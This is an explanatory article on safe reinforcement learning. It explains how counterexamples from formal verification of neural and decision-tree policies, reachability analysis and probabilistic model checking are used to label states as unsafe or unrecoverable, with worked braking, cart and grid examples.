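# Using counterexamples from formal verification to identify safe and unsafe states in safe reinforcement learning

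## Reinforcement learning, safety requirements and verifiers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and controllers for power grids. Agents make mistakes while learning, and in driving or grid control a mistake can cause a collision or a blackout. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of methods that keep an agent within stated limits during and after learning.

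Formal verification was first developed to check computer chips and software. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case within a stated domain. When the system fails the requirement, the verifier can return a counterexample, a concrete case of the failure, such as a starting position from which a robot drives into a wall. Researchers combine verification with reinforcement learning by using counterexamples to mark states as unsafe. The learning algorithm can then steer the agent away from those states, block the actions that lead to them, or retrain the agent on them.

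### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. One step later the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Many tasks break into episodes, such as single plays of a game or trips through a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh. The agent aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards discounted.

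A Markov decision process models this loop by specifying the probability of each next state and reward for every state and action. It assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that affects the future. This assumption matters for safety labels. A robot two metres from a wall may be safe at walking pace but unable to avoid a collision at thirty kilometres an hour. If the state records position but not speed, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is a correct label for it.

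Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest algorithms for learning from the loop. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest table entry for any action b in s′, or 0 if s′ ends the episode. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to the immediate one. The sum r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is a new estimate of the value of taking a in s, and the square brackets contain the difference between this and the old estimate. The learning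 rate α, above 0 and at most 1, sets the fraction of this difference that the update adds to the old estimate.

An entry improves only when the agent tries the corresponding action, so the agent must sometimes take an action that looks worse. In the usual method, ε-greedy, the agent takes the action with the highest entry most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε.

### Why trial and error reaches dangerous states

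Sutton and Barto illustrate the risk of random exploration on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, and a move over the edge has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. Q-learning learned the correct values for the shortest route, but the agent still fell occasionally because it moved at random 10 per cent of the time (ε = 0.1). Since a random move goes in one of four directions, the chance of a fall is 2.5 per cent at each step along the edge, and the chance of at least one fall in ten such steps is about 22 per cent. Sarsa, a similar algorithm that takes its own random moves into account, learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

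Both algorithms learn where the cliff is only when the agent falls off it. Suppose every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1). The first fall from a given cell lowers the entry for that cell and move from 0 to about −50, so the other moves from that cell now have higher values. The entry for the next cell along the edge is still 0. A table doesn't generalize between cells, so the agent has to fall from that cell too.

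The theory of Q-learning does not account for danger either. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and they remark that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. Taken literally, this means the agent must fall from each cell on the edge infinitely often. The result covers only tables. When a task has too many states for a table, engineers use a neural network instead. The network generalises from one state to similar ones, but the theorem does not ensure that it generalises correctly.

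Safe exploration is trial-and-error learning that rarely or never violates a safety requirement during learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the term strictly, for exploration that never visits an undesirable state, and note that this requires outside knowledge. A human teacher can supply that knowledge, and so can a verifier if it has some model of the environment.

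### Two forms of safety requirement

The −100 penalty at the cliff only lowers the return, so the policy with the highest return will include falls whenever they allow a large enough gain. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot collects drink cans. It earns reward for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. If cans are plentiful enough, the policy with the highest return keeps searching on a low battery, even though the robot sometimes needs rescuing. A larger penalty can make that policy worse than recharging, but the designer has to guess how large it should be. A safety requirement removes the guess, because a policy either meets it or fails it regardless of the reward.

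The bounded requirement covers a fixed number of steps:

for all start states s₀ in S₀ and all t from 0 to n: the state sₜ is in the safe set

S₀ is the set of states in which the agent may start, sₜ is the state it reaches after t steps under its policy, and n is the horizon. Where the environment is partly unpredictable, the condition must hold for every sequence of states that the model permits. The condition doesn't cover steps after n, so a car that is one metre from a wall at step n and still accelerating satisfies it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, state a stronger version, in which t ranges over all future steps, that is much harder to prove.

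For Alshiekh and colleagues, a requirement is a safety requirement if every run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. Their examples are a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. A violation of either can be shown as a finite trace, a list of states that can be written down and replayed. For the valve, the state must include a timer, because "open" alone doesn't record how long it has been open.

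The probabilistic requirement suits environments in which chance makes a complete ban impossible:

P≤λ[F unsafe]

This formula means that the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is at most λ. The F stands for "eventually" and comes from temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The designer chooses the threshold λ. An agent that takes ten steps along the cliff edge, with a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each, has about a 22 per cent chance of falling overall, so it fails the requirement for λ = 0.1 and meets it for λ = 0.25. Because a requirement of this kind allows some falls, a single fall does not refute it. Refuting it takes a set of paths to unsafe states whose probabilities add up to more than λ, or the part of the model that contains those paths.

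### Testing, verification and the three verdicts

Running a policy many times and counting the failures can miss rare ones. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs on average, a tester who performs 1,000 runs will see no failure about nine times in ten. More runs make a miss less likely but can't rule it out, and they cover only the situations that the tester thought to sample. Marzari and colleagues stress a further difficulty in reinforcement learning, which is that a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. Small errors can accumulate, so a policy that looks sound at every step may still violate a safety requirement after a long run.

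Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a laser distance sensor, and can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the policy network must not rate "forward" highest for any sensor reading within a stated margin of noise around the nominal one. If readings are treated as real numbers, there are infinitely many of them, so testing cannot cover them all. A verifier checks the whole set at once and returns one of three results.

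- **Proof.** The requirement holds for every case in the stated domain.
- **Counterexample.** The requirement fails, and the verifier returns the evidence, here a sensor reading at which the network picks "forward".
- **Unknown.** The verifier could establish neither.

Verifiers commonly return "unknown" either because their approximation is too loose or because they run out of time. Many verifiers save computation by using an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If this set contains no unsafe outputs, the requirement is proved. If it contains only unsafe outputs, every input in the domain violates the requirement. If it contains both safe and unsafe outputs, the verifier cannot tell whether the network can produce the unsafe ones. The usual remedy is to split the domain into smaller pieces and compute again, but in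 the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, so the verifier may run out of time. A complete verifier with unlimited time and memory would settle every case and find a counterexample whenever one exists.

An unknown verdict is not evidence of either safety or danger. Similar caution applies when a falsifier finds no counterexample, because a falsifier is a search program that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. Even a proof holds only for its domain, its horizon and its model of the environment. Checking a single decision by the lidar robot requires no environment model beyond the range of readings. Checking a requirement over many steps does require one, and Marzari and colleagues report that the over-approximations become looser as the horizon lengthens.

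### Propose, check, learn from the failure

Engineers were using counterexamples both to report bugs and to guide new proposals well before anyone applied them to learning agents. One component proposes a candidate, and a verifier checks it. If the check fails, the counterexample informs the next proposal. This loop ends when the verifier finds a proof, when it finds a failure that no new proposal can fix, or when time runs out.

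One origin is model checking, which exhaustively checks a finite model of a system against a requirement. A persistent problem is that the number of states explodes as systems grow. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) addressed this with an abstraction, a smaller model that groups many real states into one. The abstraction keeps every behaviour of the real system and may add others, so a proof on the smaller model also holds for the real system, but a counterexample may not be possible there.

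Their illustration is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The requirement is that the light always returns to red. Now merge green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" leads to itself in the small model, and the verifier finds a trace that enters "go" and stays there for ever. The real light cannot do this, which makes the counterexample spurious. (Returning to red is a requirement that something keep happening, so its counterexample is an endless trace. A spurious counterexample to a safety requirement is finite, but it arises in the same way.)

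The method has three steps:

1. Build a coarse abstraction from the structure of the program.
2. Check it. If the requirement holds, stop with a proof. If not, test whether the counterexample corresponds to a run of the real system, and if it does, report it.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, find the point at which it departs from anything the real system can do, split the merged state there, and return to step 2.

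For the traffic light, the split separates green from yellow, which removes the false trace. Finding the best possible split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, so Clarke and colleagues used a fast approximate method. They tested the refinement procedure on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which two existing versions of the model checker had failed to verify. After three refinements, it found a subtle error in the design.

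The other origin is program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau et al., 2006), a programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, and a specification of what the finished program must do, and a synthesizer fills the gaps. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) calls the technique counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, where "inductive" means that the synthesizer generalises from examples.

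In a toy example, the sketch multiplies x by an unknown constant, and the specification requires the result to equal x + x. The synthesizer starts with one example, x = 0, which any constant satisfies, and proposes 5. The verifier returns x = 1, where the program yields 5 instead of 2. With that example added, only the constant 2 fits, and the verifier proves it correct for every x. Two examples were enough because the verifier chose an input on which the wrong program failed. In *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík later generalised the algorithm to concurrent programs.

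In program synthesis, a counterexample is evidence against the candidate program, so the synthesizer changes the program. In abstraction refinement, a spurious counterexample is evidence against the model, and the program may be correct. A learning agent can run into either case. Suppose a verifier checks a robot's policy and returns a trace of six states, the last of which has the robot against a wall. The last state violates the requirement, but the trace shows only that this policy, in this model, leads from the first five states to the wall. A different action in the third state might have avoided the collision, in which case labeling that state "unsafe" would close off a usable route. Or the model may allow a skid that the real floor does not, and the robot was never in danger. Any method that turns counterexamples into labels therefore has to determine which states a counterexample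 gives the learner good reason to avoid.

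## How a verifier produces a counterexample

The check that produces a counterexample determines what a learner can conclude from it. A check of a single decision returns one input on which the policy picks a forbidden action. A check over many steps returns a region of states and the step at which the agent may enter it. In a random environment, the check returns a small part of a probabilistic model that is enough by itself to exceed the allowed risk.

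### One decision of a neural policy

To check a single decision, a verifier takes the trained network, a precondition that defines the set of inputs to consider, and the negation of the output requirement, which describes a failure. It then searches for a counterexample, here an input that meets the precondition and produces a failing output.

Take a car controller whose only input is the distance d to an obstacle, in metres. The network gives braking a score of ReLU(6 − d) and coasting a constant score of 2, and the car takes the action with the higher score. ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Braking must win at every distance from 0 to 5 metres, so a failure is a distance in that range at which the brake score is 2 or less. With x for the input of the ReLU and y for its output, the search becomes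 a list of constraints:

0 ≤ d ≤ 5,  x = 6 − d,  y = ReLU(x),  y ≤ 2

All of these are linear except y = ReLU(x), which has two cases. In the active case, x is at least 0 and y equals x, so 6 − d ≤ 2 and d lies between 4 and 5. Any distance in that range is a counterexample. For instance, braking scores 1.5 at d = 4.5. In the inactive case, x is negative, so d must be above 6, which contradicts the precondition. If both cases had led to a contradiction, the verifier would have proved the property.

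One ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a general-purpose solver may end up trying every combination. The algorithm in *Reluplex* (2017) is designed to put off choosing between cases for as long as possible. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how it keeps a value for every variable, even when some values break a constraint, and repairs the broken constraints one at a time. On the braking problem, it might start from d = 0, x = 6 and y = 0. The linear constraints hold, but ReLU(6) is not 0. Raising y to 6 breaks y ≤ 2, so the algorithm lowers y to 2 and then lowers x to match, which moves d to 4. Every constraint now holds, and d = 4 is a counterexample because braking only ties. The algorithm splits a ReLU into its two cases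 only when such repairs don't produce an answer.

Mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints while some variables must be whole numbers, offers another way to write the choice. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the encoding. It adds a variable s ≥ 0 and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

x = y − s,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ M(1 − z),  s ≤ M z

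If z = 0, then s must be 0 and y equals x (the active case). If z = 1, then y must be 0 (the inactive case). The constant M must be at least as large as any value |x| can take, and such a constant is guaranteed to exist only if the precondition bounds every input.

Finding a counterexample is hard under any encoding, because deciding whether a ReLU network has one is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof. A program can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. One flaw in the proof concerned the claim that checking is quick, since a counterexample might have too many digits to write down in a reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange fixed this by guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive, instead of guessing the input. That leaves only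 linear constraints, which have a solution of manageable size if they have any. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so making a policy network shallow does not make it easy to check. It becomes easy only if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

#### Branch and bound

Many verifiers use branch and bound instead of working through the cases one by one. They compute bounds on the outputs and split the domain where the bounds are inconclusive. For the braking network, the simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values.

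| Distances | Brake score lies between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1 and 6 | inconclusive, because 2 lies between them |
| 0 to 2.5 | 3.5 and 6 | proved |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1 and 3.5 | inconclusive |
| 2.5 to 3.75 | 2.25 and 3.5 | proved |
| 3.75 to 5 | 1 and 2.25 | inconclusive, but trying d = 4.5 gives 1.5, a counterexample |

The bounds in this example are exact because the score really is 1 at d = 5, but bounds can be looser. Suppose the coast score were ReLU(5 − d) instead of 2. Braking would then win by exactly 1 at every distance in the range. Interval arithmetic puts the brake score between 1 and 6 and the coast score between 0 and 5, so it puts braking's lead anywhere from −4 to 6, because it ignores that both scores fall together as the distance grows. These bounds prove the requirement only on pieces of the range shorter than one metre. Halving the range three times gives eight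 pieces of 0.625 metres, which are short enough. If a policy had ten inputs and each needed an equally fine division, the verifier would have to check 8¹⁰ pieces, more than a billion.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN carries linear expressions through the network instead of plain ranges. In the example with two falling scores, it would bound the lead by (6 − d) − (5 − d) = 1 and finish without a split. If a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(x + 1), and the lower line is αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. The remaining error comes from the gap between the lines, which shrinks as the pieces get smaller.

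The verifier also has to choose which input to divide. Under a common rule, it multiplies the width of each input's range by the steepness of the linear bound in that input, then splits the input with the largest product. Suppose a controller receives a distance whose range is 5 metres wide and a speed whose range is 1 metre per second wide, and the bound changes by 1 per metre and by 8 per metre per second. The products are 5 and 8, so the verifier splits the speed range, even though it is narrower.

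Li and colleagues describe a practical order of work in which a falsifier runs first, following the gradient of the network's output from many starting points towards a failure. If it finds none, the verifier computes bounds once for the whole range. The verifier splits the range only if these bounds are inconclusive. It then processes tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor and searches each piece again for counterexamples, which are often easier to find in a small region. A verifier that stops after computing bounds once is no longer complete, but according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the computation it needs in the worst case is polynomial instead of exponential.

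Anyone can check a counterexample for a single decision by running the network once, and the organisers of the annual competition for neural network verifiers rely on this. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct verdict earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored 0. When two tools disagreed, the organisers ran the network on the claimed counterexample in a standard program and accepted the verdict "violated" only if the failure occurred there. They ignored the tools' own output values because some were missing and others differed from what the network computed. No comparably short piece of evidence settles a disputed proof, which may rest on thousands of parts.

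### Many steps

The inputs to a check over many steps are a set of start states, the policy, a model of the environment, the safe set and the horizon n. The verifier computes the reachable set, the collection of all states in which the agent could be, one step at a time:

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, and f gives the next state. The verifier stops with a counterexample as soon as part of a reachable set lies outside the safe set. If it reaches step n without that happening, it stops with a proof.

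For example, a robot might start between 5 and 6 metres from a wall, with a policy that moves it 2 metres forward if the wall is at least 1.5 metres away and otherwise stops it. After one step the distance is between 3 and 4 metres, and after two steps it is between 1 and 2. The policy stops the robot in only part of this range, so the verifier splits the range at 1.5 metres. From the nearer part, the robot stays where it is. From the farther part, it moves to a distance between −0.5 and 0 metres, which means it has hit the wall. The verifier returns this region and the number 3, the first step at which a violation occurs.

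*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) builds a verifier of this kind for decision-tree policies, which pick an action by comparing one quantity at a time with a threshold. Such a tree divides the state space into boxes with one action each. The verifier cuts every reachable box along the tree's boundaries, moves each piece forward one step and checks whether any piece has left the safe set. It records the actions that led to each piece, so a violation can be traced back to earlier states. Because the number of pieces can grow with every step, it drops duplicates and any piece that lies inside another with the same action.

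The number of steps a verifier can prove safe can be low even for a policy that earns nearly the highest possible return. On CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, König and colleagues set a horizon of 200 steps. Their verifier did not prove any of the high-scoring policies they tested safe for the full horizon, and for one policy it could prove only the first 27 steps safe.

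Those figures understate safety if the boxes contain states that the agent can never reach. Suppose a car is 10 to 11 metres from a wall and approaches it at 1 to 2 metres per second. One second later it is 8 to 10 metres away. A box with these ranges also includes a car 10 metres away moving at 2 metres per second, which is impossible because a car that fast is at most 9 metres away. The next step is still computed from that state too. Zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that can slant, preserve the link between distance and speed when the step is linear. Unlike boxes, however, they cannot be cut exactly along the boundaries of a tree, so König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole and zonotopes for a second task. With either shape, a "safe" verdict is proven but an "unsafe" one may be spurious, a problem covered in a later section.

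A neural policy has no ready-made boxes, so Li and colleagues treat the network and the environment model as one function, bound its output for all states in the current box, and use the result as the box for the next step. A logical solver can also handle several steps if its constraints contain one copy of the network and the environment model for each step. A solution is then a complete trace, with a value for every state, that anyone can replay. The computation needed rises quickly, because checking a network with 300 ReLUs over 20 steps involves 6,000 choices between two cases.

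The computation can also run backward, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes. A backward reachable set starts from the unsafe states and collects the states that lead to them. The robot reaches the collision region in one step from distances between 1.5 and 2 metres, in two steps from distances between 3.5 and 4, and in three steps from start positions between 5.5 and 6. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines both directions, which improved the performance of reachability analysis in its experiments. For the robot, one step forward gives distances from 3 to 4 metres, and two steps backward gives distances from 3.5 to 4. The overlap shows the collision after three steps without either computation covering all three. When both sets are over-approximations, an empty overlap still proves safety for that number of steps,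 but an overlap does not prove a collision.

### Random environments

Where chance decides what happens next and the requirement is P≤λ[F unsafe], the check starts from a finite model that lists the states, the actions and the probability of each next state, together with the set of unsafe states and the threshold λ. A probabilistic model checker computes p(s), the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s under any policy. It sets p(s) to 1 for unsafe states and to 0 for states that cannot lead to one, and for all others it solves

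p(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The requirement fails if p(s₀) is greater than λ for the start state s₀.

Suppose λ = 0.15. From s₀ the agent moves to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ with probability 0.6. It fails from s₁ with probability 0.5 and from s₂ with probability 0.1. The total risk is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, which exceeds λ, so the requirement fails. This total alone does not show which states are dangerous. In *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013) point out that some traditional forms of model checking produce a counterexample as a by-product of the verdict, but finding a probabilistic counterexample requires a separate algorithm.

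That algorithm looks for the smallest part of the model that exceeds the threshold by itself. In the example, s₀ and s₁ together with the unsafe state carry a risk of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is above 0.15, so the counterexample leaves out s₂. The pair s₀ and s₂ carries a risk of only 0.06, which is below the threshold. If λ were 0.22, neither pair would exceed it alone, and the counterexample would have to include both.

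A counterexample can leave out states because doing so never raises the risk. *SWITSS* (Jantsch, Harder and colleagues, 2020) redirects every transition into a deleted state to a dead end from which the agent never reaches the target, here the unsafe state. If the risk in the remaining model still exceeds λ, the risk in the full model does too.

A sub-model can also be far more compact than a list of paths. For example, if the agent fails with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise stays in the same state, it will eventually fail with probability 1. A sub-model with just that state and the unsafe state is enough to show this. A list of paths would need 69 entries to pass a threshold of 0.5, because each path has a probability of at most 0.01.

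#### Finding the smallest sub-model

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, adapted the mixed-integer program of Wimmer and colleagues to learning agents. Each part of the model gets a switch that is 1 if the counterexample includes it and 0 if not. Ji and Filieri attach the switches to transitions, but for the example it is enough to attach x₁ to s₁ and x₂ to s₂. With c₁ and c₂ for the risk that reaches s₀ through each state, the core of the program is:

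minimise x₁ + x₂ − ½ p₀
subject to p₀ > 0.15,  p₀ ≤ c₁ + c₂,
c₁ ≤ x₁,  c₁ ≤ 0.4 × 0.5,
c₂ ≤ x₂,  c₂ ≤ 0.6 × 0.1

Setting a switch to 0 forces the corresponding risk to 0. With both switches off, p₀ is 0 and the first constraint fails. It also fails with only x₂ on, because p₀ is then at most 0.06. With only x₁ on, p₀ can reach 0.20, which satisfies the constraint, and the objective to be minimized is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Turning both on raises p₀ to 0.26 but also raises the objective to 1.87. The term −½ p₀ favors the riskiest among equally small sub-models. It never justifies an additional switch, because p₀ is at most 1, so the term lowers the objective by at most ½, while each switch adds 1.

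The full program contains two further groups of constraints. One lets the solver select at most one action in each state, so it searches at the same time for a small sub-model and a policy that makes that sub-model dangerous. The other prevents loops from producing false risk values. If two safe states lead only to each other, the equations for their risk are p₁ = p₂ and p₂ = p₁, which p₁ = p₂ = 1 satisfies even though the agent never reaches an unsafe state. Wimmer and colleagues exclude such solutions by numbering each state in a possible loop and requiring at least one selected transition to lead to a state with a higher number, so that the selected path must eventually leave the loop.

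Because the solver can choose the actions, the dangerous policy it finds may not resemble the agent's behaviour. Ji and Filieri therefore penalise each transition the solver includes by 1 minus the normalised Q-value of its action, so an action with a value of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.1 and one with a value of 0.2 adds 0.8. The counterexample then tends to contain the actions that the agent is most likely to take.

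Computing the risk is comparatively easy, but finding a smallest sub-model is hard. Wimmer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample of a given size exists is NP-complete. Jantsch and colleagues offer a faster method that solves a series of linear programs, penalising states with a small contribution more heavily in each round. It generally finds small sub-models, but not always the smallest. In some earlier tests it returned a larger sub-model after the threshold was lowered, even though the one it had already found was still valid. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) computes minimal sub-models for several requirements at once, such as serving every request with a probability above 0.9 while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01.

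### Which counterexample the verifier returns

A failing policy or model usually has more than one counterexample, and a learner that sees only one may fix that failure and leave the others. Ji and Filieri find more with blocking clauses, extra constraints that set switches from earlier solutions to 0. If λ were 0.05 in the example with s₁ and s₂, the first solution would again be s₁, with a risk of 0.20. Adding the constraint x₁ = 0 makes the solver return s₂, whose risk of 0.06 also exceeds the threshold. With λ = 0.15, the same constraint leaves the program with no solution, which proves that every counterexample contains s₁. A blocking clause excludes every counterexample that uses the blocked part, including ones not yet found, so the choice of what to block affects which failures the learner sees. A verifier for neural networks can similarly exclude the neighbourhood of a known failure.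 A later section covers methods that map all failures.

Verifiers also differ in when they stop searching. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) distinguishes an early-exit verifier, which returns the first counterexample it finds, from an optimal verifier, which returns the most-violating one. The most-violating counterexample is the one whose output misses the requirement by the most. In the braking example, this is measured by the brake score minus 2, which is −0.5 at d = 4.5 and −1 at d = 5. An early-exit verifier may therefore return either distance, but an optimal one must return d = 5.

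The difference matters when a program repairs the network after every counterexample. Suppose each repair raises the constant 6 in the brake score just enough to produce a tie at the latest counterexample, and that a tie now counts as a pass. The original network passes up to d = 4. If the verifier returns 4.5, the constant becomes 6.5. If the verifier then keeps returning the point halfway between the last counterexample and 5 (4.75, then 4.875, and so on), the constant approaches 7 but never reaches it, so the loop runs forever. An optimal verifier returns d = 5 at once, and a single repair to 7 is enough. Boetius and colleagues proved that repair with arbitrary counterexamples may never end. They also proved that repair with most-violating counterexamples does end for linear models and single ReLU neurons, but left the question open for full neural networks with bounded inputs.

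The theoretical weakness did not appear in the experiments, which repaired networks for aircraft collision avoidance and a network that recognises handwritten digits. Repair with the optimal verifier often needed fewer rounds, but each round took longer, and repair with the early-exit verifier was consistently faster. Using falsifiers to find some of the counterexamples could save considerably more time, although the last round still needs a verifier to prove the repaired network safe.

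## Which states a counterexample shows to be unsafe

As the earlier example of the robot and the wall showed, we cannot tell from a failing trace which of the states before the violation the agent should avoid. That depends on what would have happened after other actions, which the trace does not record.

### A cart and a wall

One example is a cart on a straight track that ends at a wall. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per step, both whole numbers. At each step the agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. Braking at speed 0 has no effect. The cart crashes if d falls below 0.

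Suppose the policy coasts while the wall is more than 5 metres away and brakes from 5 metres on. A verifier that checks this 5-metre policy from a start at 12 metres and speed 4 returns the following trace:

(12, 4) → (8, 4) → (4, 4) → (1, 3) → (−1, 2)

If the agent brakes at every step, the speed falls to v − 1, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, so the cart travels v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stops. No other sequence of actions stops it in less space, because any other choice leaves the cart at least as fast at every step. The agent can therefore save the cart exactly when

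d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

At speed 4 the cart needs 6 metres to stop, so the agent could still have stopped it in time from (12, 4) and (8, 4). In (4, 4) the cart was 2 metres short. In (1, 3) it needed 3 metres and had 1. The policy correctly braked in the last two states, but by then it was too late.

### Three meanings of "unsafe state"

Let U be the set of violating states, here those with d below 0, and let sₜ be the state that the agent reaches t steps after s. Leaving chance aside for now, "unsafe" can mean any of the following:

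| Kind of state | Condition on s | In the cart's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | s is in U | (−1, 2) |
| Unrecoverable | s is not in U, but for every policy there is a t with sₜ in U | (4, 4) and (1, 3) |
| Unsafe under the policy π | when the agent follows π from s, there is a t with sₜ in U | every state in the trace |

An unrecoverable state is unsafe under every policy, but a state that is unsafe under the current policy may still be recoverable. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the region from which a given policy stays safe forever as a subset of the region from which some policy can. States in the larger region but outside the smaller one are unsafe under the current policy but safe under some other policy. In the trace, these are (12, 4) and (8, 4).

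Terms for these states vary between papers. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß et al., 2008) calls unrecoverable states "supercritical", while *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls them "irrecoverable". The word "safe" is used even less consistently. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) points out that some authors use it for every state without a violation and others only for states from which the agent can avoid one. In the looser sense, (4, 4) is safe because the cart has not crashed yet.

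A single trace proves that all its states are unsafe under the policy that produced it. Proving that a state is unrecoverable also requires checking the other actions. From (4, 4), braking leads to (1, 3), coasting leads to (0, 4) and accelerating leads to a crash. From (1, 3) and (0, 4), all three actions lead to a crash. These nine transitions prove that all three states are unrecoverable.

The backward computation from the previous section can find unrecoverable states if it checks every action instead of only the policy's choice. In each round, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) adds the states from which every action can lead into the set found so far. At speed 4, the first round adds the distances from 0 to 2 metres, the second adds 3 and 4, and the third adds 5. Further rounds add nothing at this speed, which agrees with the formula.

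Where no model is available, a program can search by trial for actions that avoid failure. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the program plays Super Mario Bros., and whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and tries another action. If actions have random effects, it has to repeat each one, and it needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing an outcome that has a probability of 0.1. The search also finds "boundary" states, from which the agent can still escape but one wrong action may lead to an unrecoverable state. The testers start the trained agent at or near these states rather than in unrecoverable ones, where every agent fails regardless of what it has learned.

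Hans and colleagues found unrecoverable states in a simulated gas turbine, where too much fuel makes the combustion chamber hum until the vibration causes damage. At each step, the humming is multiplied by about twice the fuel level, and the agent can lower the fuel level by at most 0.05. From a level of 0.9, the humming grows almost tenfold before it stops rising, even if the agent cuts fuel as much as it can at every step. Many states with a good current reward therefore lead to damage whatever the agent does.

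### Locating the fault

The agent could still save the cart after coasting from (12, 4) to (8, 4), but not after coasting again to (4, 4). The fault in the trace is therefore the decision to coast at (8, 4).

Asking which decision would have changed the outcome gives a less precise answer. If the agent had braked once at (12, 4) and then followed the 5-metre policy, the cart would have passed through (9, 3), (6, 3), (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) and stopped just in time. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of question. The method fixes the choices along a failing path, frees the choices in some of its states, and tests whether the system can now avoid the failure. A state is responsible if, for some set of other freed states, the failure is avoidable only when that state is freed too. The method then divides responsibility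 among the states using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing credit among players. For the cart, the version that assumes good choices everywhere off the path assigns half the responsibility each to (12, 4) and (8, 4) and none to (4, 4) and (1, 3). This rules out the states where it was too late, but it does not identify the last state where the agent could still have avoided the failure. Recoverability does, which lets a learner restrict the agent as little as possible.

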